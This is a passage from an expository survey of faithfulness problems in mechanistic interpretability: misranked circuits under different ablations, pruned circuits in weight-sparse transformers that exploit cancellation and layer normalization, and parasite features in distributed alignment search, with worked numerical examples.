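For Q they always used resampling, and they ran each prompt with three different donors (the prompts that supply the replacement signals). The circuit has to match the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, because an explanation of the model should also cover its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the same standard.

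A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F. Suppose circuit B reproduces 95% of the model's answers with an average divergence of 0.30, and circuit W reproduces 90% with a divergence of 0.20. A researcher who chooses by F takes W and loses 5 percentage points of agreement with the model. The circuits in each pair have the same size, because larger circuits tend to preserve more behaviour. The misranking rates below are shares of all pairs, with ties counted as not misranked, and the losses are averages over the misranked pairs only.

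Earlier researchers found circuits in trained language models for four of the fourteen tasks: the names task, the Python documentation task, Greater-Than, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten tasks come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits.

### Planting a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built these networks to test circuit-finding methods. They assigned each step of a short program to a component of a transformer, then trained the transformer to compute each step in its assigned component.

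A program can add three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c. On the input 2, 3, 4, it computes 5 and then returns 9. If someone replaces the 5 with the first sum from the input 10, 20, 30, the program should return 30 + 4 = 34. The training makes the same swap in the network, at the component assigned to a + b, and penalizes any answer other than 34. A second penalty applies if a swap at an unassigned component changes the answer. Without it, unassigned components could contribute to the computation, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did. A third penalty applies to wrong answers when nothing is swapped. Training continued until the network passed every swap test on separate data.

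The ten planted circuits that Geng and colleagues used reproduced between 97.3% and 100% of their models' answers when run alone with resampling. One possible reason some fell short of 100% is that the original training swapped unassigned components one at a time. Evan, a researcher who later modified the method, speculated in a LessWrong post that two such components could learn to compensate for each other. Gupta and colleagues also point out that an unassigned component may still add a constant to the output, and zero ablation would remove that constant.

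### Misranking among edited circuits

Geng and colleagues first made circuits without any search. They took each published or planted circuit, removed between one part and 75% of its parts at random, and added equally many from outside it. This gave up to 180 variants per task, or 16,110 pairs. Average agreement fell as the edits grew, from 99% for the published names circuit to 48% with three quarters of it replaced.

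The table gives the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in percentage points in brackets.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
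| Ten InterpBench tasks (range of rates) | 0.7% to 16.3% | 1.1% to 21.6% | 8.4% to 70.2% |

A coin toss would misrank half of the untied pairs. With resampling, the score did far better than that on every task. With zero ablation, it did slightly worse than a coin toss on Greater-Than and much worse on two of the InterpBench tasks. The results for mean ablation are more surprising, because Hanna and colleagues had expected them to be similar to those for resampling. On the names task, mean ablation misranked four times as many pairs as resampling.

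On one InterpBench task, 72% of the edited circuits scored higher than the planted circuit under zero ablation, although these higher-scoring circuits reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The constants that zero ablation deletes may explain part of this, since a planted circuit can fail under zero ablation but work well with resampling.

### Misranking among circuits found by search

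The circuits that search methods return are a more realistic test, because no researcher would propose a circuit after replacing three quarters of it at random. Geng and colleagues ran each of the four methods 30 times per task, using a separate set of prompts, and cut each of the 1,680 resulting circuits to the size of the published or planted circuit. They then compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task.

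On the four language-model tasks, resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Across all four methods, the rate was 18.0% with resampling, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. Switching to another score did not help much, since with resampling, logit difference still misranked 16.4% of pairs and probability difference 17.6%.

These rates are higher than for the edited circuits, but the losses are mostly small. Half of the 959 misranked pairs under resampling lost 0.67 percentage points or less, and only 36 lost 5 points or more. On three of the four tasks, each circuit's Q comes from 300 answers (100 prompts with three donors), so 0.67 points is two answers. If two circuits both reproduce 95% of the model's answers in the long run, chance could easily put them that far apart on 100 prompts. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap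 for these counts, so some of the misrankings may be due to the particular prompts used. Much of this looks like regressional Goodhart. The larger losses under zero ablation, where the misranked Edge-SP pairs lost 11.75 points on average, are harder to attribute to chance.

A researcher who runs a method 30 times and keeps the top-scoring circuit most needs to know how far it falls short of the best of the 30. A rate over all pairs doesn't measure this either, because a score could rank the mediocre circuits badly and still put a good one first, or rank them well and put a bad one first.

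### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit keep computing with whatever signals the ablation supplies, so they may compute something they would never compute in the intact model. Hanna and colleagues mention the same effect in a footnote.

Suppose a component adds two signals, A and B, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The circuit keeps the connection from A but leaves out the one from B. In the intact model, A is 3 and B is −2, so the output is 1. Zero ablation sets B to 0, which makes the output 3. If the average of B is −1, mean ablation makes the output 2. If B is −4 on the donor prompt, resampling makes the output 0. The component and A stay the same, but the value passed to the rest of the circuit depends on the ablation.

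Two circuits may respond differently to such values. One might include a later component that happens to cancel the excess, and so score higher without being closer to how the model normally works. Even signals taken from a real prompt can cause this, because a signal that is normal in that prompt may be abnormal in the one that receives it.

### Restoring the original signals

If replaced signals cause misranking, restoring some of the original signals should correct it. Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results, half from the language-model tasks and half from InterpBench. The circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least half a point and were misranked on both the validation and test prompts.

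For each prompt, they recorded the signals in the intact model. They left the circuits unchanged and grouped the connections outside them by receiving component. They then picked some of these groups at random and supplied the recorded signals there instead of the replacements. They tried ten selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. If a selection made F rank the pair correctly on the validation prompts, they also tried it on the test prompts.

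This corrected 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, typically a single group of about 17 connections.

The 96% does not estimate the rate for misrankings in general, because Geng and colleagues selected the cases for persistence and for coverage of tasks and methods. A case also counted as corrected if any of up to 50 selections worked. If a random selection had a 10% chance of reversing a ranking for some unrelated reason, at least one of 50 independent tries would succeed more than 99% of the time. The tries here were not independent, and the second set of prompts rules out reversals that hold only on the first. But almost any sizeable change to the signals might still reverse some rankings. A matched control could test this by restoring equally many signals for correctly ranked pairs and counting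 how often the ranking becomes wrong, but Geng and colleagues did not run one.

Another reason the corrections at the 80% level are weak evidence is that restoring most of the original signals brings both circuits close to the intact model, so small differences can decide which ranks higher. The 60 corrections at the 5% level are more convincing because nearly all of the ablation was still in place. They show that a few incoming signals can determine the ranking. But the restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit should have computed itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so it is less clear whether they only repaired the circuit's surroundings.

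### Whether Q identifies the better circuit

All of these results treat the circuit with the higher Q as the better one. But Q also comes from running circuits with replaced signals. When F uses resampling too, both scores measure the circuit in the same kind of altered context, so context distortion affects both. They can still rank circuits differently because they use different prompts, and because F compares whole probability distributions while Q compares only the final answers.

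Sometimes that disagreement is justified. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, which is very close to the model (a KL divergence of 0.007), but its answer is "John". Another gives them 0.99 and 0.01, which is much further away (a divergence of 1.39), but its answer is "Mary", like the model's. Q ranks the second circuit higher. Someone who wants to know how the model weighs the two names would reasonably prefer the first, so a misranking of this kind is not an error in F.

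The restoration experiment has a related gap because Geng and colleagues did not recompute Q after restoring the signals. F agrees with the original Q after the restoration, but Q might have changed too.

Q always uses resampling, even when F uses averages or zeros. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank the same circuits very differently, much as Miller and colleagues found for single circuits. It can't show which ranking is right, because Q is the standard and uses resampling. Zeros are suspect for other reasons, since they can lie far outside the values a component normally produces, but if Q had used zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

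Greater-Than, the task with the most striking figures, is the one exception to the definition of Q. On this task, an answer counts as correct if the year is later than the starting year, whatever GPT-2 answered. A circuit that always answered "99" would score almost perfectly but explain very little about GPT-2. KL divergence would rightly penalize that circuit.

These objections do not account for the whole effect. Among the edited circuits for the language-model tasks, 333 pairs lost at least 5 points under resampling, where F and Q share a context. Among the circuits found by search, the circuit with the lower Q scored better on all three measures (KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference) in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three ablations. The loss was at least 5 points in 144 of those comparisons. Researchers cannot rely on these scores, even when they agree,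 to find a circuit that gives the model's answers.

### Matching the answers without the mechanism

A circuit with a high Q may still reach its answers by different steps from the model's. For example, on several InterpBench tasks Q ranks circuits found by search above the planted one. On one task the planted circuit reproduced 97.8% of the answers, while the 30 circuits from EAP-IG averaged 100%.

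With zero ablation, F ranked the planted circuit above all 30. By the study's definition, these are 30 misrankings because the planted circuit has the lower Q. One of them is among the 100 cases in the restoration experiment, where it counts as corrected because F then ranked the EAP-IG circuit above the planted one. That change is an improvement if the goal is to reproduce answers, but the original ranking may have been right if the goal is to find the mechanism that Gupta and colleagues planted.

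It may also have been wrong, because an EAP-IG circuit could contain everything essential in the planted one. InterpBench specifies its circuits mainly as sets of components, and Geng and colleagues had to convert these to connections by keeping every outgoing connection of each component. On this task, the conversion turned the 14 connections in the original description into 177. Many of these are probably unnecessary, and a search could replace them with more useful ones without making the explanation worse.

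Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism. They describe their finding as a failure of faithfulness to rank circuits by behaviour. The planted models would allow a stricter test of whether a circuit recovers the mechanism, because their builders know which component should hold each intermediate value.

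## Pruned circuits that a weight-sparse transformer does not use

Even a correct circuit in an ordinary network can be too tangled to read, because each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training language models that lack almost all of these connections, and the circuits they extracted were small enough to draw in full. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, later found that the same kind of extraction can return small, readable circuits that work differently from the model they came from.

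### Few weights, then few nodes

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep every weight at first and lower the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. However, such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary, dense model of the same ability.

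The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The nodes of a circuit here are much smaller than those in GPT-2's names circuit, which are whole attention heads. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

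To find a circuit, a search learns a mask over the nodes. It gives each node a number between −1 and 1, keeps the nodes with positive numbers, and fixes every other node at its average activation over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to minimize

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where the task loss is the cross-entropy loss on the correct continuation, and c sets the price of a node. The procedure then trims the mask to the fewest nodes that reach a loss of 0.15, at which the correct continuation typically has a probability of about 86%.

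This objective ignores the full model's predictions, so a circuit improves its score by being right where the model is wrong. ACDC and Edge-SP, in contrast, aim for a low KL divergence from the model. The search is also more thorough than the formula suggests, because Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches for every combination of model and task while tuning settings such as c. The results improved dramatically towards the end. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to correct its confidence, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

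At equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

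OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, calls such circuits "both understandable and sufficient to perform the behavior". A circuit can be sufficient without being what the model uses, so Gao and colleagues made further checks. When they ablated a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed. They also chose three circuits that looked simple, spent about a day on each, and tested their descriptions of the nodes by changing activations.

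One of these three circuits decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. According to the explanation, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. This average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the model should overlook the nesting in long lists. The unpruned model did make this mistake, in a way that tracked the strength of the signal, which is a fairly good outside check on the explanation. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so long lists may also be hard for models that count brackets in some other way, but the link to the signal's strength is more specific to this explanation.

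### A perfect score by cancellation

A circuit can pass the tests of sufficiency and necessity and still misrepresent the model. Suppose, for example, that four components contribute to the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's. A adds 4, B adds 3, C subtracts 5 and D adds 1, for a total of 3. The example uses zero ablation.

| Components present | Margin | Logit difference recovered |
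|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D (the full model) | 3 | 100% |
| B | 3 | 100% |
| A and B | 7 | 233% |
| B and C | −2 | −67% |
| A, C and D | 0 | 0% |

B alone matches the full model exactly because the contributions of A, C and D sum to zero. B also looks necessary, since removing it from the full model leaves a margin of 0, which makes the answer no better than a guess. But the model also depends heavily on the others. Removing A would lower the margin to −1 and make the answer wrong, while removing C would raise the margin to 8. Anyone who took B for the whole mechanism would predict that removing A changes nothing.

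Restoring the ablated components one at a time reveals the problem. Restoring only A raises the margin to 7, and restoring only C flips the answer. A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which components outside the circuit to restore, as researchers already do when training some decompositions of a network's weights.

Minimizing Gao and colleagues' objective would select A rather than B. Both circuits have one node, but A alone has a margin of 4 and therefore a task loss of 0.018, so it does the task better than B or the full model, which both have a loss of 0.049.

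With four components, B is the only smaller subset that scores exactly 100%. But 20 components have more than a million subsets, and a transformer has thousands of nodes, so a search has far more chances to find a subset whose contributions happen to cancel. In a real network the contributions also vary between prompts, and the cancellation has to hold for all the prompts. This is easier on narrow tasks because their prompts are similar.

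### The standard of causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", a test that replaces activations in ways that should make no difference under the explanation. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* distinguishes two kinds of replacement. Each node in the explanation receives its activation from another input that is equivalent under the explanation, while nodes that are unimportant under the explanation receive theirs from any other input. The loss after all these replacements, called the scrubbed loss, should stay close to the original loss if the explanation is right.

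According to the explanation, one neuron in the quotation-mark circuit carries only the type of the opening mark. Its activation might be 2.1 on one string with double marks and 1.3 on another. Causal scrubbing swaps these two values, and if the loss rises, the neuron's exact activation matters in a way the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing also gives every node outside the circuit the value it had on an unrelated piece of code.

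The sparse models pass only part of this test. Gao and colleagues checked whether a node's exact strength matters by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This often worked, but not on every task. Replacing the nodes outside the circuit with their averages is a weaker test than replacing them with activations from other inputs, and in early experiments the stronger test was much harder to pass.

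They still think using averages has little downside. Averages can push a model into states it never normally reaches, but such states should harm performance much more often than they help, so a circuit should look worse than it is and seldom better. They also point out that resampling from a paired prompt hides whatever the two prompts share, as it did in Miller and colleagues' compiled program. In a task about whether a variable holds a set or a string, for example, resampling hides the part of the circuit that copies the variable's name.

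The argument about harm is convincing for a circuit that someone fixed in advance, but much weaker for one that a search selected for low loss. If an unnatural state helps in only one mask out of a million, it will hardly affect the average mask, but an optimizer minimizing loss may well end up at that mask. In the example above, most ways of removing three of the four components change the margin, but a search for a margin of 3 would still find B.

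### Good masks for random networks

Researchers already had reason to distrust learned masks. Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) took image-classification networks with random weights and learned only which parts to keep. The masked networks performed well even though their weights had never been trained, so the search for the mask must have supplied the solution by selecting connections that happened to work together. Conmy and colleagues' experiments with scrambled weights supported the same conclusion.

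This result is different from the lottery ticket hypothesis, though one reader of Drori's post confused the two. The hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialized network contains smaller subnetworks that, when trained on their own, reach similar accuracy to the full network in a similar number of steps. The experiments on random networks leave out that training, so they are more similar to circuit pruning, which also keeps the weights fixed and changes only the mask.

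The same reader made the better point that a mask's success on a random network does not prove that circuits in trained networks are illusory. Someone who sorts through enough randomly shaped bits of metal will eventually find one that works as a screw, but the shape of an ordinary screw still tells us something about its purpose. Drori directly tested the separate question of whether pruning invents circuits in a trained, sparse model.

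### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori trained three sparse two-layer models and one dense one on a collection of simple stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. Drori closely followed Gao and colleagues' pruning method, except for replacing the removed nodes with zeros, because this usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss.

The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up when Drori tested it, counting nodes instead of edges. Drori used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about one named person, choosing "him" or "her" after a sentence about two, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, every sparse model had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also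 looked understandable.

Drori then changed the target words in the first task to "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The target for "when rita went to the woods," was now another "when". Stories don't continue like this, so the rule would not have helped the model predict its training text. But a pruned circuit of about 30 nodes learned it almost perfectly. Its loss was below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the target word.

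The ordinary version of the task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds this difference "somewhat reassuring", and it does suggest that the model's own computation is more useful for the real task. If pruning can produce a 30-node circuit for a rule that the model never learned, a 30-node circuit for a real task is poor evidence that the model uses it. A 10-node circuit is better evidence, but the circuit for the ordinary task had problems too.

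### Missing attention and changed nodes

In one circuit for the ordinary "he" or "she" task, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends from the last word back to the name. It computes a query at the last position and a key at every earlier position, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The pruned circuit contains no query or key nodes, so all positions match equally and the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence.

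The circuit still gets the right answer because the search kept only value nodes (which carry the information a head copies) that are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. An even average over seven tokens then contains the name's gender at a seventh of its strength and very little else. In the circuit, the head collects gender information from anywhere in the sentence, but in the model it picks out the name. This difference could lead to different predictions for a sentence with two names, where an even average would mix their genders.

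Some nodes also change their meaning when their surroundings disappear. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A node in the first layer, "him" or "her" task | Negative on women's names | Positive on men's names |
| An attention output in the second layer, same task | Signals the gender of the first name | At the last word, does not depend on the first name |
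| An MLP output in the second layer, punctuation task | Separates questions from statements | At the last word, does not separate them |

The change in the first-layer node may be fairly harmless. Suppose the node normally receives an extra signal of 2 on every name, and its value is 2 for men's names and 0 for women's. If pruning removes the extra signal, the values become 0 and −2. The node's value still differs by gender, but someone describing the node from the circuit would wrongly conclude that it becomes negative on women's names, when in the full model it becomes positive on men's names.

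The other two are more serious because, in the full model, these nodes lack the information that the circuit uses them for. One possible cause is cancellation. If a gender signal reaches a node by two routes with opposite signs, the node carries no gender information in the full model, and removing one route turns it into a gender detector. Whatever the cause, a researcher who inspected only the pruned circuit would describe something the full model does not have. Geng and colleagues call such effects context distortion, and comparing each node's activations before and after pruning is an easy way to notice them.

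Gao and colleagues made a related check on the quotation-mark circuit, which treats one query as a constant. They set that query to a constant in the full model and ran the model on ordinary code. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant is therefore a good but imperfect description of what the full model does, and the evidence for it comes from the full model rather than the pruned circuit.

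### Two rules that fit the same prompts

In the "him" or "her" task, the correct pronoun matches the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people had different genders in all of the prompts that Drori used for pruning. A circuit could therefore get the right answer by matching the first name's gender or by using the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", with two male names, the first-name rule gives "him" and the second-name rule gives "her".

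One of the sparse models gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on mixed prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her". Drori ran the pruning 100 times on this model, varying only the random starting mask and the order of the prompts, and kept the 77 runs with a loss below 0.15. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, because they implemented only the second-name rule.

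Drori concludes that the model itself must have been using the first-name rule. The drop from 0.89 to 0.81 is also consistent with a mixture, in which the first-name rule dominates and a weaker second-name rule favors the wrong answer on same-gender prompts. If so, the circuits that failed show a minor part of the model's mechanism and omit the main one. Whether or not there is a mixture, these circuits mislead a reader about how the model behaves on new prompts.

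New prompts with mixed genders would not have exposed the failure, because both rules fit those too. Adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably fix this case, but a researcher would have to think of the second rule first, and a less obvious shortcut might go unnoticed. Running the search many times is a partial safeguard. The 77 circuits had similar losses but gave opposite answers to the same new prompts, so they could not all match the model.

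### Small signals and layer normalization

Drori also found a way for a few nodes to produce the effect of many. Before a transformer computes its logits, layer normalization divides the final residual stream vector by its own size. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write into this vector, so the vector shrinks, and dividing by its smaller size enlarges whatever is left.

Suppose ten nodes each write 0.5 in the direction of the correct answer, for a total of 5, while other nodes write 12 in an unrelated direction. The vector's length is √(5² + 12²) = 13, so after normalization the correct direction has a value of 5 ÷ 13, or 0.38. If a circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes and cuts the unrelated signal from 12 to 0.5, the length falls to 0.71. The correct direction then has a value of 0.5 ÷ 0.71, or 0.71, which is almost twice the original value even though the circuit keeps only a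 tenth of the correct signal.

To prevent this, the experimenter can record the divisor in the full model and reuse it in the pruned one. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be only 0.5 ÷ 13, or 0.04. When Drori froze the divisors, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, as one would expect if pruning had been exploiting the rescaling.

Freezing produced circuits that handled same-gender prompts better in the larger of two sparse models and worse in the smaller one, which surprised Drori. The difference might be an artifact of the search settings, which Drori tuned once for each model and task and then used for all 100 runs. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle, though it does not remove every kind of unfaithful circuit.

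### Zeros, averages and the case for sparse training

One could defend Gao and colleagues by pointing out that they used averages, while Drori used zeros. Drori accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would have taken around 100 nodes for the simple "he" or "she" task. Drori had switched to zeros early in the project because they gave smaller circuits at the same loss, and cites this as an example of the danger of improving the trade-off between size and loss for its own sake. A commenter on the post had generally found that zeros gave larger circuits than averages in their own experiments, so the advantage of zeros may depend on the model.

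Using averages as replacement values would not remove all of these problems. If every query and key in a head is set to its average, the matches are again equal at every position, and the head again attends evenly. The confusion between the two pronoun rules comes from the choice of prompts, so it could arise with any replacement value. However, Drori tested new two-layer models trained on stories, not the code models that Gao and colleagues released. The results show that this kind of pruning can go wrong, but not how often it did in the original work.

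Drori also limits the criticism to the pruning, saying that the results are little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. However, the sixteenfold difference between sparse and dense models was measured using pruned circuits, so problems with the pruning could affect it too. The ratio might hold under a better method if pruning exploits shortcuts equally in both kinds of model, but shortcuts that are easier to find in one kind would distort it. Drori therefore proposes repeating the comparison with a pruning method that meets some better standard of faithfulness.

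Such a standard is hard to define. Drori measured each node's importance by how much ablating it alone raised the task loss, then counted how many of the 20 or so most important nodes each circuit contained. All the circuits scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no recognizable meaning. Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their usual range, so a good explanation might leave them out.

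In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of pruned circuits and found evidence for sparse training. They removed one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then proposed 100 rules for where the weight matters, for example after a quotation mark, and they kept the best one.

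A rule's score depends on how much of a weight's effect occurs where the rule applies and how much occurs elsewhere. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.008, those positions account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%, so the rule passes the 75% threshold. A rule may apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect.

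| Share of nonzero weights with a passing rule | Text used to choose the rule | One new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Choosing the best of 100 rules inflates the scores of all four models on the text used for the choice, and it inflates the dense models' scores proportionally more. The sparse models' advantage is therefore larger on new text. This supports the idea that sparse training makes a network easier to understand, though even in the best model 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. A rule also describes only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

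### Repairs to the search

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applies the learned masks of Gao and colleagues to image classifiers and changes the search in response to Drori's findings. Zhang searches for a circuit that reproduces the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Layer normalization in the circuit must divide by at least the full model's value, which stops small signals from growing. Before comparing circuit sizes across models, Zhang trims the circuits until they all agree with their models equally well.

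Zhang made sparse models by deleting 70% or 90% of a trained dense model's weights and then retraining it, whereas Gao and colleagues trained theirs to be sparse. The circuits in Zhang's sparse models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's circuits, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. They contained a slightly larger share of the nodes, 15.6% to 15.9% compared with 15.0% in the dense model. This is a reason to be cautious about the sixteenfold difference, which was measured in edges. Drori's node counts suggest that training with sparse weights does shrink circuits, at least with the original pruning method. Zhang suspects that a model can organize its computation around sparsity during training, and that deleting weights afterwards is too late.

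Zhang measured agreement between circuit and model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the limit on layer normalization, agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model's circuits, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for those of the models with 90% of their weights deleted. A comparison without the limit could therefore make the sparse models' circuits look smaller than they are. The flaw that Drori identified can change which model appears simpler, as well as which circuit a search finds within one model.

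Zhang also tested the dense model's circuits with a test that the search did not use. Deleting 70% of the model's weights without retraining damages its predictions for many kinds of image. For each of 100 kinds, Zhang restored some of the deleted weights inside that kind's circuit, which undid 93% of the total damage. Restoring the same number of weights in other circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. For the American alligator, the worst-affected kind, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% after Zhang restored weights in its circuit.

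These circuits evidently contain much of what the model depends on. But they average about 11,000 nodes each (15% of 74,160), far too many to read the way Gao and colleagues read their 12-node circuit. The restoration test also does not show how the nodes work together. Zhang's changes do not address the failure on same-gender prompts, where a circuit matches the model on the prompts used for the search but not on others.

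## Alignments between network and algorithm that work through unrelated directions

Some researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for its variables in a network's activations, whereas a circuit search starts with the network's parts and works out afterwards what they compute. Researchers train a map between the variables and the activations until swapping part of one input's activation into another's changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a map can score well by joining two directions that the model itself does not connect.

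### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

The theory behind this approach is causal abstraction, which treats an algorithm as a simplified version of a network if the two respond the same way to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, says interpretability researchers must avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

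A simple algorithm for the names task uses one intermediate variable to record whether the first or the second name appears again, then outputs the other name. For "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the variable is "second" and the output is "Juana". If someone overwrites the variable with "first", the algorithm outputs "Kristi".

An interchange intervention makes the same change in the network. The experimenter runs the network on this sentence (the base) and on another sentence in which the first name repeats (the source), then copies the piece of activation that supposedly holds the variable from the source run into the base run and lets the base run continue. If the network now outputs "Kristi", it matches the altered algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two match. Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench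 models to match their algorithms under swaps like these at known places. Here the network stays fixed, and the experimenter searches for the right piece to swap.

### Training the map

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for directions instead. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions to swap. The method rotates the activation into a new set of coordinates, replaces the first few with the source's values, and rotates back. For a single direction v of length 1, this amounts to

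new activation = base + ((source − base) · v) × v

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's prediction after the swap matches the algorithm's answer. The objective is therefore a smooth version of the accuracy that researchers then report, usually on new pairs of inputs.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) take a score of 100% to mean that the algorithm faithfully explains how the network behaves under the swaps performed. In their view, the higher the score, the more confidently a researcher can reason about the algorithm as a stand-in for the network.

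### A gender signal that turns verbs plural

Suppose one coordinate of a model's activation is −1 after a singular subject and +1 after a plural one, and later layers use it to choose between "is" and "are". If we add another coordinate that is −3 after "man" and +3 after "woman" but that no later layer uses, the model behaves exactly as before and continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

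Someone proposes the absurd algorithm that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. With gender as the first coordinate and number as the second, the base "man" is (−3, −1) and the source "woman" is (3, −1). The search tries the direction at 45 degrees to both axes, v = (0.71, 0.71). The source minus the base is (6, 0). Its component along v is 4.24, so the swap adds 4.24 × v = (3, 3) to the base. This moves the activation to (0, 2), and the positive number coordinate makes the verb plural. The reverse swap, from "man" into "woman", moves (3, −1) to (0, −4), and the verb stays singular. Both results agree with the algorithm, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

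Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, with a steering direction, which changes the output.

A rotation cannot amplify a weak signal. If the gender coordinate were only ±1, the same swap would move (−1, −1) to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. A map that can also stretch and skew the axes avoids this limit. It could use gender as its first coordinate and number − 2 × gender as its second. For "man", the second coordinate is −1 + 2 = 1. The swap changes gender from −1 to 1 and keeps the second coordinate at 1, so number must rise to 3.

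Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever a layer has both directions and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. The directions can be at right angles and concern unrelated properties. Rotations can also find parasites, but under stricter conditions. One condition is that the discriminative signal exceeds the largest normal value along the steering direction by more than the threshold for changing the output, as 3 exceeds 1 in the example.

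### Gender agreement and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues tested whether this happens in trained models by comparing ordinary rotations with a slightly more flexible map. The flexible map rotates the activation, then applies a linear map to only two of the new coordinates and swaps the first of them.

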